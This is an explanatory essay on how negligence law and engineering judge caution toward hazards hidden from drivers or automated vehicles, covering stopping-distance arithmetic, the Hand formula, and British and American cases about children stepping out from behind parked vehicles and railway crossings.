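# What counts as reasonable caution toward hazards an AI cannot see

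## Unseen hazards, stopping distance and the law of negligence

Drivers, robots and software agents often have to act while part of their surroundings is out of view. The usual example is a car passing a van parked at the kerb. The van creates an occlusion, a region hidden from the driver or the car's sensors, and a child might be standing in it. Usually there is no child, but the driver has to choose a speed before finding out, and the speed that would protect a child who steps out is well below the speed people normally drive on a street.

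Judges and juries face this problem after an injury, when they decide whether the driver was negligent, which means roughly that the driver took less care than a reasonable person would have. They can decide a case without putting a number on "reasonable". Engineers face the problem in advance and need numbers, because they have to write speeds, distances and assumptions into a robot or an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver.

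### Why speed is the main precaution

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers during the reaction time plus the distance it covers while braking. At speed v, with reaction time t, the car travels v·t before the brakes act. If the brakes then slow it at a steady rate a, it needs v/a seconds to stop and averages half its original speed over that time, which adds v²/(2a). So:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

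The distances below are for a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | about 6 m |
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 7.6 m | 4.4 m | about 12 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 13.4 m | 13.8 m | about 27 m |

Suppose the child steps out 12 metres ahead. A car doing 17 mph stops just in time, and a car doing 20 mph hits the child at about 14 mph. A car doing 30 mph covers the 12 metres in nine tenths of a second, before the brakes come on, and hits the child at full speed. Even a system that reacted in a fifth of a second would need more than 16 metres to stop from 30 mph, because faster reactions don't shorten the braking distance. If the street has room, a driver can also steer wide of the van to see past it sooner. The outcome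 depends mostly on the speed the driver chose in the few seconds before the child became visible.

Engineers can also use the formula to find the top speed at which a car can always stop within its sight distance, which is how far ahead the driver or the sensors can see that the path is clear. For a sight distance d, that speed is √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. With the same reaction time and braking, a sight distance of 8 metres allows about 12.5 mph.

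That answer is incomplete. The lane beside the van may be visibly empty for 100 metres. The sight distance falls to 8 metres only if somebody decides that the strip of road a hidden child could step into does not yet count as clear, and physics does not settle that decision.

English judges are wary of the arithmetic for a related reason. In the High Court case *Jessica Rose Gadsby v Julie Hayes (formerly Emms)* (2024), about a 12-year-old hit by a car at a pedestrian crossing, the judge repeated an earlier warning against turning expert evidence on reaction times and stopping distances into a "fixed framework or formula". An English court treats the stopping-distance formula as evidence of what a careful driver could have done, even though an engineer can adopt it as a rule.

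### Three kinds of unseen hazard

An object may block the view, as the van does. A hazard may also be too far away for the sensors to detect, or in a spot that no sensor covers, such as the ground under the vehicle. Or the sensors may record a hazard that the software fails to recognise, as when a camera captures a pedestrian and the software classes the shape as something else or discards it.

Hidden hazards and unrecognised ones need different remedies. Software can use the sensors' positions and ranges, and its detection of the van, to work out which regions it has no data on, so designers can have the vehicle slow down near them. When the software fails to recognise a pedestrian, it has no such signal and treats the spot as empty road. The remedy then is mostly better recognition and more testing. The human equivalent is a driver who looks straight at a pedestrian without noticing them,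 which a court would treat as a poor lookout. The cases compared below mainly concern blocked views and limited sensor range, where the gap can at least be detected in advance and someone has to decide how to respond.

### What a negligence claim requires

Negligence is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Carelessness alone does not amount to it. "The law takes no cognisance of carelessness in the abstract", as Lord Macmillan put it in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case on which the modern British law rests. The injured person, the claimant, has to establish four things:

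- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
- Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care that the law required in the circumstances.
- Causation: the breach caused the harm.
- Damage: the claimant suffered harm of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

A driver who races past the van on an empty street may be careless, but no one has a negligence claim if the driving causes no damage. If a child runs out so close to the bumper that a car at a careful speed would have caused the same injury, the speeding driver has breached the duty of care, but the breach did not cause the injury.

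Lawyers expect the same elements of negligence to apply to harm from AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on such harm in July 2026. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce saw no conceptual reason why negligence could not apply. An AI system has no legal personality, so a claimant has to sue a person or a company, such as the developer or the operator.

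Courts use reasonable foreseeability, the legal test of whether a careful person would have recognised a risk in advance, at more than one of these stages, which causes much confusion. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, wrote of its "triple role" and its "accordion-like meaning". At the duty stage, courts have used it to decide whether the defendant had to consider people like the claimant at all. At the breach stage, it bears on how much care the defendant should have taken. At the last stage, courts use it to decide which of the resulting harms the defendant must pay for. The Privy Council, the London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, made foreseeability the test at that last stage in the first *Wagon Mound* case of 1961 (ICLR, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Co Ltd*).

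The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics, tries to separate these uses of foreseeability. It recommends that courts stop using foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists, but keep it central to breach. For the last stage, it prefers to ask whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct careless. In its example, a father hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. A dropped gun is foreseeable, but the father was careless because the gun might fire, so he is not liable for the foot injury.

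In the parked van case, the dispute is nearly always about breach. Duty is rarely in doubt, since drivers owe care to pedestrians, and a child struck by a car has suffered the harm that makes speeding past vans dangerous.

### How large a risk must be before it calls for a precaution

On 9 August 1947 a cricket ball hit Miss Stone as she stood in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Manchester. The batsman was just under 100 yards away. The club had played there since about 1864, and the top of its fence was about 17 feet above the pitch. According to Lord Porter, witnesses had established that about six balls were hit into the road in 38 years. She sued the club, and the House of Lords ruled against her in *Bolton v Stone* (1951).

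Everyone agreed that the club could foresee a ball leaving the ground, since it had happened before. Lord Porter held that this was not enough: "there must be sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". He reasoned that if a bare possibility were enough, nobody could safely drive a car. Casebriefs' *Bolton v. Stone* sets out Lord Reid's test, which was whether the risk to someone on the road was so small that a reasonable man, thinking about safety, would have thought it right to do nothing. He added that a club should not play there at all if it cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. The cost of precautions therefore carries little weight once the risk is substantial.

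Ignoring a small risk can still be negligent after *Bolton*, as the Privy Council held in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, known as *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (decided in 1966, reported in 1967). A ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour because someone had failed to close a valve. Sparks from welding ignited cotton debris in the oil, and the fire destroyed boats and the wharf. E-Law Resources' *The Wagon Mound No.2* explains that the shipowners were in breach, although the chance of a fire had been low, because a fire would be serious and preventing it would have cost nothing. The judges found "no justification whatever" for the discharge, which was an offence and wasted the owners' own oil. The cricket club in *Bolton*, by contrast, was doing something lawful that people valued, and could have removed the risk entirely only by giving it up.

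The size of the risk does not by itself decide whether someone was negligent. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), where a boy was hurt by an abandoned boat on council land, Lord Hoffmann said that "reasonably foreseeable" is not "a fixed point on the scale of probability", according to the Law Gazette's report, and that a court should also consider whether avoiding the risk would have involved undue cost. Under *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), an Australian court first decides whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk of injury, and then what that person would have done about it, given the size and probability of the risk and the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of acting.

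The parked van falls somewhere between the cricket ball and the oil. Driving is lawful and useful, and slowing down is a small burden. In driving cases, English judges distinguish a "real risk", which calls for reasonable precautions, from a "mere possibility", which does not call for extraordinary ones. They have applied this distinction in several cases where children emerged from behind parked vehicles.

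### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to state the balance exactly is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. Two men working with a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly. The six barges drifted off together, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C* near the bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

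Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving her unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L:

B < P·L

The case is relevant to unseen hazards, although it is famous as an economics lesson. The leak was out of sight, and the precaution at issue was having someone there to go below and look.

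Hand put no figures into his formula. He thought a general rule impossible because the danger varies with place and time, and grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. He weighed that danger against the burden on the bargee, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that in that harbour, with wartime traffic, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the man had an excuse. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

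The American Law Institute states the same balance in words in section 3 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reprints. The primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions to reduce or eliminate the risk. Zipursky stresses the repeated word "foreseeable". The relevant probability is the one a reasonable person would have estimated at the time, not the true probability as an expert might calculate it afterwards. A defendant can be negligent without having thought of the risk. According to the drafters' comments, reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how likely an injury is. For a robot, that could mean edging forward to see round the van, or carrying another sensor.

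The formula's influence in practice is uncertain. *Harmful Precautions* (Perry, 2023) finds that it is dominant in American judgments and finds similar tests in Australia, Canada, England, Ireland and Israel, but notes that American judges leave the formula out of their instructions to juries. Other scholars dispute that it describes what earlier courts did.

Perry objects that the formula, as courts use it, leaves out the costs a precaution imposes on people other than the one taking it. He imagines a driver taking a bus to a hospital at 50 mph. Slowing to 30 mph would cost the driver $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm, so under the usual test the driver must slow down. But the passengers are medical staff, and their late arrival would cost patients $480. Slowing down would therefore cost $530 in total, more than the $500 of expected harm it prevents. English courts already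 have some room for this kind of argument, because section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 (reproduced in Foundation for Science and Technology, 2008) lets them consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent a desirable activity or discourage people from taking part in it.

For a single parked van, B is small. Dropping from 30 to 17 mph for 30 metres adds under two seconds, plus the time spent braking and speeding up again. But a driver would have to slow down for every parked van, and almost none of them hides a child about to step out. No driver has the numbers needed to weigh that lost time against the risk of hitting a child, although researchers in Braunschweig have used the formula to derive a speed limit for passing parked vehicles.

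### Who decides

Anyone who sets or judges a level of caution therefore has to decide which possibilities to guard against and how much burden to accept in doing so. In the United States, a jury normally makes the final decision on both. The Restatement insists on this and lets a judge decide only where reasonable minds could not differ. In English road cases, a judge sitting alone usually decides breach as a question of fact, based on the particular circumstances.

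*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) restates the orthodox position that foreseeability is objective, so a document the defendant drafted cannot determine what a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen. Even if a manufacturer has written that its vehicles need not allow for children behind vans, a court may still find that they should have. Such documents do carry weight as evidence. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce's drafters expect courts to consider industry guidance, expert opinion and testing when they set the standard for AI.

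*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI as reasonable at a task if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone, human or machine, who performs that task. Courts would not have to reconstruct what went on inside the software, and the standard would tighten as machines improved. But an automated driving system could pass a van too fast, hit a child and still count as reasonable because it injures fewer people overall. Under Hand's approach, a court would have to examine the circumstances of that incident, including the van, the street and the time of day.

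## Children behind parked vehicles in the British courts

British judges have been deciding cases about children behind parked vehicles for about fifty years. They use a short verbal test and many earlier rulings. The test is loose, so most of the argument is about the facts.

### Real risk and mere possibility

The High Court in *Gadsby* applied a test that separates a real risk from a mere possibility. It took the test from *Chan v Peters* (2021), where the judge had taken it from *AB v Main* (2015). A risk is real if it would have been apparent to a reasonably careful driver with common sense and some experience of how pedestrians, particularly children, behave. Such a driver takes reasonable precautions against a real risk, but need not take extraordinary ones against a danger that would not have occurred to them.

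The test combines two Court of Appeal rulings. Lord Justice Buckley described the sensible, experienced driver in *Moore v Poyner* (1975), where a child ran out from in front of a parked coach. Lord Justice May distinguished risks from possibilities in *Foskett v Mistry* (1984). His original wording, which Mrs Justice Patterson quoted in *Rainford v Lawrenson* (2014), differs slightly from the modern version. He said that taking no precaution is negligent if "the possibility of the danger emerging is reasonably apparent", but not if it "would never occur to the mind of a reasonable man".

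Reasonable drivers consider that a child may be behind a parked van. The Highway Code, the official rulebook for road users, warns them about children who "could step into the road", and courts assume that drivers know the Code. But the chance of a child being behind any one van is too small to justify crawling past every van.

When a danger is foreseeable, judges decide how much precaution it requires. The judge in *Gadsby* accepted that a child might step onto the crossing while the lights were green for cars. She held that the driver had to look out for children and drive at 20 mph or less, but did not have to slow to 14 mph, let alone 10. As with the cricket ball in *Bolton v Stone*, the danger was foreseeable, but the law did not require every possible precaution against it.

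### Drivers who were going slowly enough

In *Kite v Nolan* (1982), a driver came to an ice-cream van on one side of the road and three parked cars on the other. According to a case summary on the website Road Traffic Accident Law, he slowed almost to a standstill to let an oncoming car pass, then accelerated to about 15 mph. A five-year-old boy ran out from between the parked cars. The trial judge found that the driver could have avoided the boy only by driving at less than 5 mph, and that the driver was not negligent. On appeal, the boy's side argued that the driver should have realised the serious risk of a child running across on a sunny day, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the driver.

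*MW v Wilkinson* (2025) is the most recent ruling on a young child emerging from behind a parked car near a school. A five-year-old became separated from his older brother on the way home and crossed the road alone. His brother called to him to stay there, but he turned back, and a pickup truck hit him. Road Traffic Accident Law's *MW v Wilkinson* puts the truck's speed at no more than 20 mph, on a road with a 30 mph limit and an advisory 20 mph limit near the school. The boy's lawyers argued for 10 to 15 mph. According to LexisNexis' *MW v Wilkinson (EWHC, England and Wales)* (2025), they argued that an unaccompanied child on the pavement was reason enough to slow down. The judge disagreed. School had finished 25 minutes earlier, and the boy had been walking normally until he moved "impulsively" from behind a parked or stationary vehicle.

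*Gadsby* did not involve a parked vehicle. Drivers could see the crossing from 50 to 60 metres away, and the hazard was that one of the children waiting beside it might step out. The defendant approached at about 20 mph on a green light. When her car was about 1.25 seconds away, the girl stepped into the road, looking left but not right. The girl's lawyers argued that the driver should have slowed to 10 mph or less by 10 metres from the crossing. They relied on an earlier Northern Irish case in which, they said, the court had required crawling speed. The judge distinguished that case because the driver in it had been passing houses on a very narrow country road, with hardly any margin for error, and had failed to notice the child.

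Drivers have also won at higher speeds. In *Chan v Peters* a 17-year-old jogged out from behind a parked car outside a school after two friends waved from across the road. 12KBW's *Liability in Road Accidents Involving Pedestrians* (2022), a talk from a London barristers' chambers, records that the driver was doing about 25 mph, had not slowed for the school and did not have a foot over the brake. But it was not the end of the school day, and the judge dismissed the claim.

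### Drivers who should have done more

In *Toropdar v D* (2009), a driver asked the court to declare that he was not responsible for hitting a ten-year-old boy. According to Road Traffic Accident Law's report of the case, several cars and a bus were parked on the driver's side of the street, near an education centre where the boy was playing with friends. The boy ran out from in front of the bus. The driver was within the 30 mph limit, but the judge found that 27.5 mph was too fast. According to the report, even a driver who was covering the brake and expecting someone to emerge would have hit the boy before he could react, but a driver who had braked while approaching the bus would have been going slowly enough to stop.

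In *Paramasivan v Wicks* (2013), a 13-year-old boy ran between two parked cars at dusk on a suburban road with shops. According to Road Traffic Accident Law's *Paramasivan v Wicks*, the driver was doing 25 mph and did not notice the boy until he hit him. The court held that the driver should have noticed a gathering of children and slowed to about 15 mph. It also reduced the boy's compensation by 75 per cent for contributory negligence, the claimant's own share of the blame. Courts judge a child's share by what they could reasonably expect of a child of the same age, intelligence and experience.

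In the Scottish case *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus on a country road, and a car doing about 50 mph hit her. The trial judge held the driver negligent but reduced her damages by 90 per cent. The first appeal court lowered the reduction to 70 per cent, and the UK Supreme Court lowered it to 50 per cent.

A driver can be negligent even at low speed. Pedestrian Law Scotland's *O’Connor v Stuttard [2011] EWCA Civ 829* describes a nine-year-old playing with friends on a quiet street in Oldham. He stepped backwards off the pavement, and a car moving slowly but very close to the kerb injured his foot. The trial judge thought the driver had no need to stop or sound his horn, but the Court of Appeal held that the driver had been negligent. The children were in plain view, so he could have done more than slow down.

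In *Richardson v Butcher* (2010), Mr Justice Burnett held that a driver who had looked too late was negligent. An eight-year-old boy ran out of an alleyway after dark, crossed the far lane and stopped in front of her car, which was doing about 25 mph. Plants and garden walls hid him until he was almost at the pavement, but he was then in view for at least two seconds before he stopped. The car covered 22 metres in that time, and the driver first saw him when he was between 11 and 17 metres away. The boy recovered damages in full.

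| Case | Speed | What the driver could have seen or known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kite v Nolan* (1982) | about 15 mph | Ice-cream van, parked cars, sunny day | Not negligent |
| *Toropdar v D* (2009) | 27.5 mph | Parked bus and cars near an education centre | Negligent |
| *Richardson v Butcher* (2010) | about 25 mph | After dark; boy in view for over two seconds | Negligent, full damages |
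| *O'Connor v Stuttard* (2011) | slow | Children playing beside a quiet street | Negligent |
| *Paramasivan v Wicks* (2013) | 25 mph | Dusk, shops, a gathering of children | Negligent, damages cut by 75% |
| *Jackson v Murray* (2015) | about 50 mph | School minibus on a country road | Negligent, damages cut by 50% |
| *Chan v Peters* (2021) | about 25 mph | School nearby, but not at leaving time | Not negligent |
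| *Gadsby v Hayes* (2024) | 15–20 mph | Children waiting at a crossing, green light for cars | Not negligent |
| *MW v Wilkinson* (2025) | 20 mph or less | Lone child on the pavement, school out for 25 minutes | Not negligent |

### What turns a possibility into a real risk

Visible children are the most important sign that a driver should take more care, and their behaviour matters more than their presence. The judge in *MW v Wilkinson* gave examples that might call for more care, such as a child facing and heading into the road, standing distracted by the kerb, or chasing a ball or another child. The judge in *Gadsby* looked for a "red flag" of this kind, such as small children already on a dual carriageway, and found none in a few schoolchildren waiting at a crossing.

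Time of day matters mainly because it affects whether schoolchildren are likely to be nearby. In *MW v Wilkinson*, the accident happened twenty-five minutes after the school bell, which was late enough to help the driver. In *Gadsby*, children were walking home at the time of the accident, but the judge still accepted a speed of 15 to 20 mph because the pavements were wide, the view was good and the lights showed everyone when to go.

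The type of parked vehicle is a weaker guide to the outcome than one might expect. A bus or a school minibus suggests that people may be crossing nearby, and both of the drivers who passed one at speed lost. The driver in *Kite v Nolan* won, even though he was passing an ice-cream van, which is about as strong a sign of children as a parked vehicle can be. Such a sign calls for a lower speed, but he was already doing only about 15 mph, having almost stopped a moment earlier to let another car pass.

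Local knowledge can count for or against the driver. The driver in *Richardson* admitted knowing that the area had sweetshops and that pedestrians might be about. In *Gadsby* the witnesses all knew the area and its schools, and the judge noted that none of them had thought the scene crowded or chaotic. For an automated driving system, the equivalent would be any map data on schools, bus stops and playgrounds, which its designers can choose to use or leave out.

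The outcomes are only partly consistent. In built-up streets, the drivers in the table who won were mostly travelling at 20 mph or below, and those whom judges criticised for speed were at 25 or above. *Chan v Peters* is an exception, since the driver was going as fast as the one in *Paramasivan*. The visible gathering of children in *Paramasivan* is a fair reason to treat those two cases differently. It is harder to see why one driver should have slowed to 15 mph for a group of children on a pavement when another had no reason to drop below 20 for a five-year-old walking alone, who was, if anything, less predictable.

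The rulings are uneven partly because courts of appeal generally leave a trial judge's findings about speed alone if there was evidence for them, as *Phethean-Hubble v Coles* (2012) illustrates. Two judges can therefore reach different answers on similar facts, and both rulings can survive. A court can also find a driver negligent but reduce the damages for contributory negligence. In *Paramasivan*, the driver's side paid only a quarter of the damages. The rulings support slowing down for particular cues before a child appears, but they are not precise enough for an engineer to read the table as a list of safe and unsafe speeds.

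### Would a slower car have prevented the injury?

A driver who went too fast is not liable if the injury would have happened anyway. In *Sam v Atkins* (2005), a Land Rover was passing a row of vehicles at about 20 mph when a pedestrian stepped out from in front of a van. Cooper (2015), in *Beware the coincidence of location fallacy*, explains that the trial judge called the speed "negligent" but found that only a speed of 2 or 3 mph would have avoided the accident. The Court of Appeal agreed that the driver was not liable, but said "negligent" was the wrong word because negligence includes causing the harm.

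A court has to compare the driver's speed with one that the law would have required. At 27.5 mph, the speed in *Toropdar*, a car covers about 12 metres in a one-second reaction time. With firm braking, it could have stopped within 12 metres from about 17 mph, which a court can reasonably require beside a parked bus. In *Gadsby*, the driver was about 9 metres from the crossing when the girl stepped out. A car doing 10 mph needs only about 6 metres to stop, so at that speed the driver could have stopped in time. The claim failed because the judge did not think that careful drivers had to go that slowly through a green light.

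These figures are based on human reactions and would be somewhat different for a machine. If the 5 mph in *Kite v Nolan* was based on a one-second reaction and firm braking, the boy came into view about 2.6 metres ahead. An automated driving system that reacted in a fifth of a second could have stopped for him from about 10 mph. From 15 mph it would still have hit him, at about 12 mph. The courts also make allowances that a machine may not need. Burnett wrote that nobody can expect drivers to be "all-seeing", because they have to check their mirrors and may be slow to notice one hazard while watching another. A claimant hit by a vehicle with cameras all round could argue that the vehicle should not get this allowance.

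A driver who sees a hazard too late to stop may still be able to swerve. In *Curry & Anor v Ehrari*, Lord Justice Moses (2007) described a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car and was hit one second later by the nearside mirror of a builder's truck. The driver never saw her, though his passenger did. One second is too short to stop a truck at ordinary town speeds, but it may be long enough to swerve slightly. According to the case report *Ehrari v Curry and Another*, the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the driver was 30 per cent to blame, because he might have swerved clear if he had been looking.

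A slower car may also cause less serious injuries. Experts in *Gadsby* said that below about 10 mph a car typically causes very minor injury, if any, while at 10 to 15 mph it usually lifts a pedestrian onto the bonnet. The judge cited 2011 research by Brian Tefft in which the average risk of severe injury reached 10 per cent at an impact speed of 16 mph. These are averages, but a claim concerns one person's injuries. In *Stewart v Glaze* (2009), Mr Justice Coulson held that if the lower speed would still have been above roughly 10 mph, a court will usually need medical evidence before it can find that the injuries would probably have been avoided.

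The outcome can depend on who has to prove causation. The claimant normally does, but in *Phethean-Hubble* the Court of Appeal said that once a court has found that a driver was going too fast, it should realistically be for the driver to show that the accident would also have happened at a safe speed. The judge in *Gadsby* applied this in her fallback reasoning. If she had found the driver negligent, the defence would have failed to show that the same injuries would have happened anyway. According to Thompsons' *Road Traffic Accident Cases*, a law firm's digest, the Court of Appeal accepted in *Puffett v Hayfield* (2005) that a judge may find that excessive speed was a cause without saying what speed would have been safe. Such a ruling doesn't give engineers a speed they could program into a controller.

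### The coincidence of location

A driver's earlier speeding is not a legal cause of an accident merely because it put the car at that spot at that moment. Lawyers sometimes argue that it is, because if the driver had kept to the limit a mile back, the car would have been somewhere else when the child ran out. Judges call this the coincidence of location fallacy. Lord Justice Jackson explained it in *Gray v Botwright* (2014) with the example of a motorist who speeds from point A to point B, slows to a proper speed, and then has a collision that is not his fault.

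The fallacy did not apply in *Gray* itself. One driver had gone through a red light about 50 metres before the collision, and the other had turned across the road without looking. The trial judge blamed only the driver who turned. On appeal, Jackson pointed out that the red light was meant to keep the first car away from that part of the junction, and the court split liability equally.

Road Traffic Accident Law's *Atkinson v Kennedy* describes an accident in Newcastle in September 2021 involving a lorry and a seven-year-old who ran into the road. The driver had approached a junction at about 35 mph, above the limit, but had slowed to 11 or 12 mph for the turn when the child ran out. The judge held that the accident was unavoidable and that a lower speed would not have changed the outcome.

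Cooper thinks courts could do without the phrase, since asking whether the breach caused the injury gives the same answer. He is probably right about most road cases, but the idea does help with one point about parked vans. A driver who passes the van at 30 mph instead of 20 arrives sooner, and at 20 the child might have crossed before the car got there. That lost time matters, even though it also looks like a coincidence of timing, because drivers slow down beside a van partly to give people time to appear and get clear.

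### Hindsight and reconstruction

When a judge hears one of these cases, everyone in court already knows that there was a child behind the vehicle. In *Stewart v Glaze*, Coulson warned that a court can end up holding a driver to the standard of an ideal driver rather than a reasonable one, especially when it hears from reconstruction experts. He quoted Lord Justice Laws, who had said that a duty worked out at leisure in a courtroom can start to look like "a guarantee of the claimant's safety". Psychologists have found the same hindsight bias in experiments. Judges mostly counter it by reminding themselves of it, which is a weak safeguard.

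The reminder affects results. In *Gadsby*, the claimant's expert suggested that a reasonable driver near that crossing would have been ready to brake, cutting the average reaction time from about 1 second to 0.6 or 0.7 seconds. The judge called this a counsel of perfection. Judges balance such remarks by saying, nearly as often, that a car is "potentially a dangerous weapon".

The courts are also wary of the experts' numbers. In *Lambert v Clayton* (2009), Lady Justice Smith warned trial judges against treating guesstimates as secure findings of fact. In *Gadsby*, both experts estimated the car's speed partly from how far it threw the girl, using a distance of about 6 metres. That distance came from an inaccurate sketch plan drawn up by her own solicitor. The true figure was nearer 4.5 metres, which lowered the midpoint of the estimates from about 19 mph to about 16. The girl's expert had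 also added about 5 mph based on his personal experience. When the dispute is over whether a driver should have been doing 15 mph or 20, errors of this size can be as large as the difference between the two speeds.

Reaction times are also uncertain. The experts in *Richardson v Butcher* rejected the 0.68 seconds used in the Highway Code's stopping distances because it came from tests in which people waited with a button in their hands. They preferred 1 to 1.5 seconds. At 25 mph, with 8.5 metres of braking, that gave a total stopping distance of 19.7 to 25.3 metres.

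The calculation often depends on the testimony it is supposed to check. In *Barrow & Ors v Merret & Anor* (2021), Richard Hermer QC, sitting as a deputy judge, had to decide whether an 11-year-old had been walking or running when a car hit him. There was no camera footage, and the only eyewitness called for the boy had given at least five accounts. Hermer declined to put the experts' evidence ahead of the witnesses' because the experts' opinions on the cause of the collision depended almost entirely on what the witnesses remembered. Those memories can also fade in the years before a trial. i-law's *Reliability of evidence given by minors in RTA claims* notes that the accident in *MW v Wilkinson* happened in February 2014 and came to trial in July 2025. Speed and sensor data recorded by the vehicle would settle many of these factual disputes, but not what speed was reasonable.

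Ms Justice Obi repeated the cautions in April 2026 in *Maina Kumari Rai v Advantage Insurance Company Limited (t/a Hastings Insurance)*, where the car's own windscreen pillar had hidden an adult pedestrian for part of the driver's turn into a slip road. One expert used a model to estimate that the pillar blocked the view until about 0.7 seconds before impact in one scenario and 1.2 seconds in another. The other expert criticised the model. They also disagreed about how long the pedestrian had been crossing, with one estimating 2.18 to 4 seconds and the other 1.7 to 2.7. Lady Justice Smith had explained in *Lambert* that if a judge cannot choose between such accounts, the claim fails because the claimant has the burden of proof.

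## Fixed rules for blocked views: railway crossings, fog and sight distance

British law requires drivers to be careful, and after each accident judges decide what a careful driver would have done. Lawyers call this kind of requirement a standard. A rule specifies the required conduct in advance, such as "stop before the line" or "drive no faster than 20 mph". Rules are far easier to program, and for over a century courts and lawmakers have tried to write one for people who cannot see what is coming.

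### Stop, get out and look

A train killed Nathan Goodman in daylight as he drove a truck over a railway crossing he knew. A railway building 243 feet up the line blocked his view. He slowed to 5 or 6 mph about 40 feet from the crossing. His widow's lawyers said he could not see past the building until he was 12 feet from danger, and that the engine was still behind it then. The train was doing at least 60 mph, so it covered those 243 feet in less than three seconds.

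In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a jury found for the widow of a driver killed by a train at a crossing, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railway. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously close must stop and get out of the vehicle, though stopping and looking will usually be enough. A driver who relies on not hearing a train and takes no further precaution does so at his own risk. Holmes accepted that juries usually decide what due care requires, but thought that where the standard of conduct is clear, courts should lay it down "once for all". The rule was harsh because most American courts then awarded nothing to an injured person who had been at all careless.

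The *Goodman* rule lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, had to cross four tracks to reach an ice depot. Box cars on the first track blocked his view of the main line. He stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on, still listening. A passenger train going 25 to 30 mph hit him on the main line. The lower courts applied *Goodman* and ruled against him without letting a jury decide.

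The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that getting out to look is uncommon, "very likely to be futile, and sometimes even dangerous". At a curve, the driver learns nothing by getting out. On a straight track, a train at 30 mph covers a quarter of a mile in the roughly 30 seconds he might need to return to his vehicle and set off, so he might do better to keep going with his eyes and ears open. Pokora also had nowhere good to leave his truck. The railway might shunt the box cars into it if he left it on the first track, and if he left it at the kerb, what he had seen would be out of date by the time he walked back.

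The railway argued that Pokora could have glimpsed 130 or 140 feet of the main line just before he cleared the box cars. Cardozo replied that seeing 130 feet of track was no protection if the train was 150 feet away. At 30 mph, a train 150 feet away arrives in 3.4 seconds. Crossing is therefore safe only if the driver can see more empty track than a train could cover while the truck crosses, and that distance depends on how fast trains run there.

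Cardozo kept the duty to look when looking would help, and he thought *Goodman* was correctly decided on its facts. By his account, Goodman had 18 feet in which he could plainly see the train. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car going 6 mph stops in about 11 feet. Goodman could have stopped in time by looking from his seat, so the Court did not need a rule about getting out of the car.

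Cardozo objected more broadly to judges inventing rules with no "background of experience" behind them and then applying them to unusual situations. He left a jury to decide whether Pokora should have done more.

Some of his practical objections do not apply to a machine. A truck with a camera on its front bumper does not have to send anyone out to look, whereas Pokora sat perhaps five feet or more behind the front of his truck. Others still apply, since an automated truck programmed to stop wherever its view is blocked might stop on the first track, in the path of the box cars.

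### Driving within the distance one can see

Other rules limit a driver's speed instead of requiring a stop. Ohio, Michigan and several other US states prohibit driving too fast to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead". A driver who breaks Ohio's rule is automatically negligent, but the state's courts apply it only if the driver hit something that was ahead in the vehicle's path, was stationary or moving the same way, did not appear suddenly, and was reasonably discernible. A driver who meets a sudden emergency through no fault of their own may also be excused.

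The last of Ohio's conditions helps a driver who hits a dark trailer on an unlit road. It would help the developer of an automated driving system less if the system has lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and works in the dark.

In Britain, rule 126 of the Highway Code advises drivers to go at a speed that lets them stop "well within the distance you can see to be clear". Breaking the rule is not an offence in itself, but either side in a court case can cite the breach as evidence. English judges once came close to making such a rule binding. In 1933 Lord Justice Scrutton said that anyone driving in the dark must be able to pull up within the limits of their vision. Later judges refused to treat this as law, and in *Morris v Luton Corporation* (1946) Lord Greene said he hoped the supposed principle would stay in its grave. English and American judges both tried a fixed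 rule and dropped it, within about twenty years of each other.

Germany has kept a fixed rule. Section 3 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), the national road traffic code, requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see. On roads so narrow that drivers might endanger oncoming vehicles, they must be able to stop within half that distance, because two cars meeting there both need room to stop.

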